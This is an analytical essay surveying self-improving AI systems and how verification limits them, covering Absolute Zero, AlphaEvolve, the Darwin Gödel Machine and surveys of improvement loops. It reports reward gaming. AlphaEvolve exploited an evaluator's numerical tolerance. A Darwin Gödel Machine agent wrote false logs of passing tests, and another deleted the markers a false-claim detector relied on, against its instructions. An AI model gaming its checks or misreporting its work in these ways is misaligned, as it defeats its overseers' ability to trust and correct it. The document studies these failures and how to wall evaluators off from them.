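If the weights on outside data are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of its original size and tends to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The weights shrink towards zero in both cases, so a loop can rely less and less on outside data and still correct itself, provided the weights don't shrink too fast. Chen and colleagues report that Zenil earlier claimed a model degenerates if these weights tend to zero. Zenil and colleagues now consider that claim too strong. The formula assumes that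 the outside data are correct and cover everything the model needs to learn, which is optimistic for most kinds of reasoning.

Outside evidence can come from rules, proof checkers or physical measurements as well as from people. A chess program can generate all of its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who has won. But the rules of chess define one fixed task, and Zenil and colleagues point out that a system improving across many fields may also need to improve its evaluator. If the system proposes a new test of legal advice, something has to determine whether the new test is better than the old one, and a high score on the old test can't do that. Chen and colleagues call loops "open-ended" only if they change their own criteria in this way, and nearly all of the papers in their survey study loops that don't.

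## Self-improving systems and the objectives they were given

One argument for giving a self-improvement loop a fixed criterion, such as a benchmark score, is that open-ended improvement needs a measurable objective the system can't game, or it will eventually raise its score without getting better. Three systems from 2025 offer evidence on this claim. Absolute Zero invents its own training tasks, AlphaEvolve rewrites programs that solve a user's problem, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code.

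### Absolute Zero

In ordinary RLVR, people supply the questions and the reference answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes coding tasks and then solves them. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from a description and half of a set of input–output pairs.

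Python also checks the answers. Suppose a program reverses a list and drops the first element of the result, and the model has to find an input that gives [2, 1]. The original input was [1, 2, 3], but [1, 2, 7] also passes, because Python checks an answer by running the program on it. When the model reconstructs a program, Python also tests it on pairs withheld from the model, so a program that only stores the visible answers fails.

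The model earns a separate reward for proposing tasks. If it solves a task in a share $s$ of its attempts, the proposal earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-s & \text{if } 0<s<1\\ 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1.\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75. This rule blocks some obvious exploits. For example, if a program ignores its input, every input the solver suggests is correct, so the solver's success rate is $s=1$ and the proposal earns nothing.

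However, the proposal reward is only a proxy for how much the model can learn from a task. A program might scramble a word so thoroughly that the model can only guess the result. If one guess in eight is right, the proposal reward is 0.875, even though the model learns nothing from the task. Chen and colleagues report that proposers in such loops can converge on a narrow range of problems that score well, which leaves the solver with too little variety to learn from.

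Zhao and colleagues measured progress on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks that played no part in either reward.

| Starting model | Further training | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | its own tasks | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
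| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | its own tasks | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, but the two were trained from different starting models. The curated mathematics problems worked slightly better than the model's own tasks when training started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. When it started from the coding version, the model's own tasks worked much better than the curated coding problems.

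The mathematics gains are large for a system that trained only on code, and they suggest that the model didn't game either reward enough to prevent it from learning. But Qwen models improve at mathematics after many kinds of training, and Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points on average from training on its own tasks. Part of the Qwen gain therefore probably came from skills the model already had.

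People still chose Python, the three kinds of task and the rules for both rewards. Absolute Zero can generate new tasks indefinitely, but it can't change what counts as a correct answer or train on tasks that Python can't check.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs but does not change its own procedure. A user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that language models then alter some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-ranking programs return to the database. The search also preserves variety in features such as program length, so that one early success doesn't dominate later candidates.

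AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method, published in 1969, needed 49. Anyone can check this result by expanding the algebra. AlphaEvolve also improved data-centre scheduling, circuits in AI chips and the code that multiplies matrices on them. Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

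AlphaEvolve gamed its evaluators. Terence Tao, a mathematician who helped test it on dozens of problems, described a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The evaluator allowed a tiny numerical error in the distances, so AlphaEvolve made them look equal by putting many of the corners in almost the same place, which produced a useless shape.

The mathematicians could recognise this as cheating because the original problem was exact, and they could then repair the evaluator, though such repairs take a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The objective could be gamed at first, and people made it harder to game by examining what the search produced. This would be much more difficult for a problem without an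 exact statement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof before it changed itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with tests on coding benchmarks. The system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite this code, but the model's parameters stay fixed.

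In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent studies records of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new agent then tries 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. The archive keeps any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. High-scoring agents with few descendants are the most likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.

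The best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. The standard error is about 3.5 points, so a lucky choice among 80 agents can't explain the 30-point gain. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selection had exaggerated the improvement, but the agent still scored more than twice the original agent's 14.2%.

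Most of the changes Zhang and colleagues describe are ordinary engineering. The agent gained tools for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing specific text. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped under conditions different from those of the search.

| Test of an agent evolved on one benchmark | Original agent | Evolved agent |
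|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent doubled its score on Polyglot, which would be surprising if it had only learned quirks of the SWE-bench tests. This is good evidence that it became better at programming, but little evidence about other kinds of reasoning, since both benchmarks contain coding tasks.

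Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents became better at improving themselves. When the original agent made all the changes, progress was good at first and then slowed. When improved agents made the changes, progress continued for longer. This worked because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so one score measured both abilities. An agent that gave better legal advice would not necessarily be better at rewriting its own code.

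Zhang and colleagues found that an agent sometimes claimed to have run a set of tests and wrote a false log that showed them passing. They then tried using the system to reduce these false claims. Their detector looked for markers that the agent's code printed when it really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. This kept the detector from finding false claims but did not solve the problem.

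The agent could do this because its score was based on evidence produced by code it was allowed to edit. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that better ability and an easier definition of success can produce the same score, and that no amount of testing inside the loop can tell them apart. It recommends putting the evaluator, the test tasks and the rule for accepting changes where the system can't edit them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench results are more credible because its agents could not edit the benchmark or the procedure that ran the search.

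### Loops that also improve their own procedure

Later systems can edit more of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search. An agent with an average score may still make changes that lead to better agents several generations later. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, and it improved in several domains.

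Tan and colleagues tested how much a self-improving system gains from being able to revise its own improvement procedure. Their system, MetaRSI, can change a model's training data, its parameters, and the instructions and tools around it. They ran it for five rounds on a Qwen model and measured the model's average score on two benchmarks of agentic coding and two of mathematics and science questions. Over the five rounds, the score rose by 20.7 points with a fixed procedure and by 26.2 points when the system could also revise the procedure.

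The gains shrank in both cases. With the revisable procedure, the model gained 7.2 points in the second round and only 1.4 in the fifth. Its average score had risen from about 40% to about 66%, so a shortage of unsolved tasks probably doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Tan and colleagues believe that such a loop can only rearrange and strengthen abilities the model already shows, and that anything else has to come from outside. Five rounds on four benchmarks can't establish a general limit, but self-improvement showed no sign of speeding up in these results.

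### Searching for novelty

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that a score can hinder a search. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The conventional method favoured networks whose robots finished close to the goal. In the harder of two mazes, this led robots into dead ends near the goal, because the correct route first went away from it.

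Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. If $x$ is a robot's final position and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the nearest final positions of other robots, its novelty is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another one that stops there gets a low score, so the search shifts to other places. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, and the conventional method solved it in 3. Both methods solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

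Lehman and Stanley conclude that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, for example, but the engineers who developed the tubes were not trying to build computers. Similarly, two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a loop that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive of earlier agents and always built on the latest one, one bad change made later progress harder.

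This is strong evidence against using a score as the only guide to a search, but weaker evidence against having an objective at all. The maze still had a goal, and a program checked whether a robot had reached it. Novelty search didn't use the goal to guide the search, but the researchers needed it to know when they had found a solution.

The success of novelty search also depended on its measure of novelty, which was where the robot finished. In a closed maze, a robot can keep finishing in new places only by learning to get around walls. Lehman and Stanley then removed part of the outer wall, so robots could also reach new places by wandering away from the maze. Novelty search reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the conventional method.

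Language models have far more ways to stray from the intended objective. A system searching for legal arguments worded unlike anything it had written before could score well with nonsense. A better measure would compare the ideas behind the arguments, but someone would have to decide which differences matter.

### Who decides what is new

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this dependence part of their definition. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen everything the system produced up to time $t$ and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the expected error. The system's output is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is some $T'>T$ with

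$$\ell(t,T')>\ell(t,T),$$

so that the observer's existing knowledge keeps becoming less adequate. It is learnable if seeing more of the output always helps:

$$\ell(t',T)<\ell(t,T)\quad\text{whenever } t<t'<T.$$

A field of mathematics might be open-ended, since its later theorems surprise people who know only the early ones but make sense to people who have followed the work. A clock isn't open-ended, because anyone who understands it can predict it indefinitely. A screen of random dots isn't either, because watching it longer doesn't help anyone predict the next picture.

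Observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. An average player finds its moves novel earlier in training than an expert does. Eventually, the average player can no longer learn from them because the style is too unusual. Once researchers choose an observer, they can measure open-endedness, so a search for novelty relies on a fixed observer instead of a fixed objective.

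Hughes and colleagues also ask whether a system could be its own observer. That would remove the need for a person, but the system would supply its own reward. Zhang and colleagues mention using language models in place of human judgments of what is interesting. Such a model is an LLM judge, so a policy trained against it could learn to write whatever the judge rates as interesting.

Even a perfect judge of novelty would not check whether the results were right. A system could meet the definition of open-endedness by producing a series of increasingly subtle false proofs, each surprising and each easier to understand after the earlier ones. Searching for novelty can help a system find candidates it would miss by optimizing an objective, but a mathematician would still want Lean to check the proofs.

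### AI research as a hard case

Only part of the work in AI research can be checked by measurement. Anyone can compare the numbers from a training run, but researchers have to argue about which question to study and whether the answer matters.

Weak-to-strong supervision is a research problem with a numerical target. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They usually measure success by how much of the gap between the two models this training closes:

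$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model with weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels}-\text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on true labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had agents work towards a numerical target in weak supervision research. An agent with such a target can try an idea, read the score and try another without asking a person to judge the idea. But it could also raise the score by getting correct labels another way, such as by running the code in a programming task, and researchers would then learn nothing about weak supervision.

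In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied work without such a target by giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

This contrast fits the claim that agents do better with a measurable objective, but the two studies also differed in the problems they gave their agents and in how they judged the results, so the contrast doesn't show that the objective caused the difference. Two papers are also a very small sample, and authors may prefer an approach that resembles their own. A cleaner test would give the same agents one research question twice, once with a numerical target and once without, and have independent experts review both papers without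 knowing which was which.

Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for those experts. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals whose soundness human reviewers had rated. All twelve frontier models tested tended to be too optimistic about them. A loop that used one of these models to choose its next project would therefore accept too many unsound ideas.

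Choosing a direction also involves more than judging proposals. Chen and colleagues point out that someone has to think of the possible questions and notice when an old question is no longer worth answering. A loop with an accurate and honest evaluator could keep improving its answers to such a question, and its scores would not reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of failure especially hard to detect because the evidence for it lies outside the loop's criteria.

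For now, outsiders often can't check even the routine parts of automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Also, only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

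Nine of the 24 systems ran in a closed loop. In seven of these, the loop only re-ran experiments mechanically. The developers of another claimed a stronger check, but nobody outside the project had confirmed it. The only system with an externally validated check inside its loop predates language-model agents. Ding and colleagues warn that two people classifying the same systems agreed less about how autonomous they were than about which files had been released, so these counts are approximate. The counts also cover only public systems, and AI companies may have better private ones.

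Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and if they were too generous, the 26% is too high. The increase would be more reliable than the 26% itself if the models made the same mistakes in both months. But the work they rated had changed, and Zhou's experiments showed how much a judge's error rate can change with the text it reads. Even an accurate figure would only measure who directed the work, not whether the research was correct or whether Claude had chosen good questions.

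### Is improvement strongest where checking is strongest?

Chen and colleagues rank signals from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, with execution feedback such as tests second and learned judges third. They say the strength of demonstrated improvement follows this order. However, they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and a single person classified the 1,250 papers.

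Tan and colleagues collected 45 self-improving systems and counted 55 improvement loops across 22 domains. They then placed each domain on a five-level scale according to how people check work in it.

| Rung | How people check the work | Domains | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or matching an exact answer | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation or numerical calculation | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | 2 |
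| 4 | An experiment with an instrument | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | Expert judgment | 6 | 1 |

Domains on higher rungs tend to have fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75, where −1 would mean they always do. Economics, history, philosophy and medicine have no loops, although models do well on exams in these subjects. Tan and colleagues conclude that verification determines where self-improvement is possible.

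Chen and colleagues counted loops without measuring how much each one improved its system, so ten loops that each gained one point would count for more than a single loop that transformed its field. Their correlation therefore describes where researchers have built loops, but does not establish their claim about how well loops work.

The way Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs also contributes to the pattern. They placed each domain by how a benchmark of its practical work is scored. "Graduate science questions" is a domain on rung 1 because a program can mark multiple-choice answers. History also has multiple-choice exams, but they treat those as tests of recall and put history on rung 5, where experts judge the work. Several rung-1 domains, such as olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, are kinds of test more than fields of work. When some newer systems didn't fit the original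 list, Tan and colleagues added four domains named after the systems' testbeds, all of which are on rung 1 or 2.

Each loop is placed on the rung of its domain, even if it used a different kind of check. One system used a rubric to improve a coding agent, but it counts under software engineering, on rung 1. The only loop in law counts on rung 5, although it predicted the charges in legal cases, a task whose answers a program can check. These two cases are too few to change the overall pattern, and the second supports the broader argument because even in law the researchers picked a checkable task.

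The pattern also comes mostly from loops being common in many domains with automatic checks and almost absent elsewhere. Among the 13 domains on rungs 1 to 3, the rank correlation is only about −0.31, which could easily be chance, so the data don't show that each step up the ladder makes a further difference.

Tan and colleagues considered whether models' ability in a domain could explain the number of loops instead. For the 17 domains with a suitable exam score, they calculated partial correlations, which estimate the effect of one factor with the other held constant. The correlation was −0.67 for the rung and +0.45 for ability, and only the first was statistically significant. With only 17 domains, both estimates are too uncertain to establish which factor matters more. Some ability scores are also out of date, since those for history and philosophy come from GPT-4o. Newer scores would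 probably be higher in domains that have no loops, which would make ability a weaker explanation.

Easy measurement is a more serious alternative. The census included only systems with a numerical result on a named benchmark, which excluded any improvement that nobody could score. Tan and colleagues say that 69% of the systems used a target that a machine could check. They classify rewards from games and simulators as "open", but a program calculates those too, and including them raises the share to 91%.

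Suppose one loop made a coding agent 5 points better and another did the same for a legal adviser. The coding agent's developers could confirm the gain overnight with a few thousand tests, while the legal adviser's developers might need hundreds of cases and several years, and would probably publish nothing in the meantime. A survey would then show stronger improvement in coding, even though the two loops worked equally well. AI researchers also know more about programming than about history, and have more use for a better coding agent.

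Better evidence comes from experiments that change the reward but score every version against the same known answers. Shafayat and colleagues used majority votes as the reward, and Zhou used a judge's verdicts. In both cases, the failures appeared only when the reward didn't come from known answers. Easy measurement can't explain that difference, because the scoring was the same for every version.

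These experiments support Chen and colleagues' claim for tasks that have an answer key. Few experiments have tested whether a loop guided by expert judgment could improve a model at history or economics. Tan and colleagues ran their system only on code, mathematics and science questions with definite answers.
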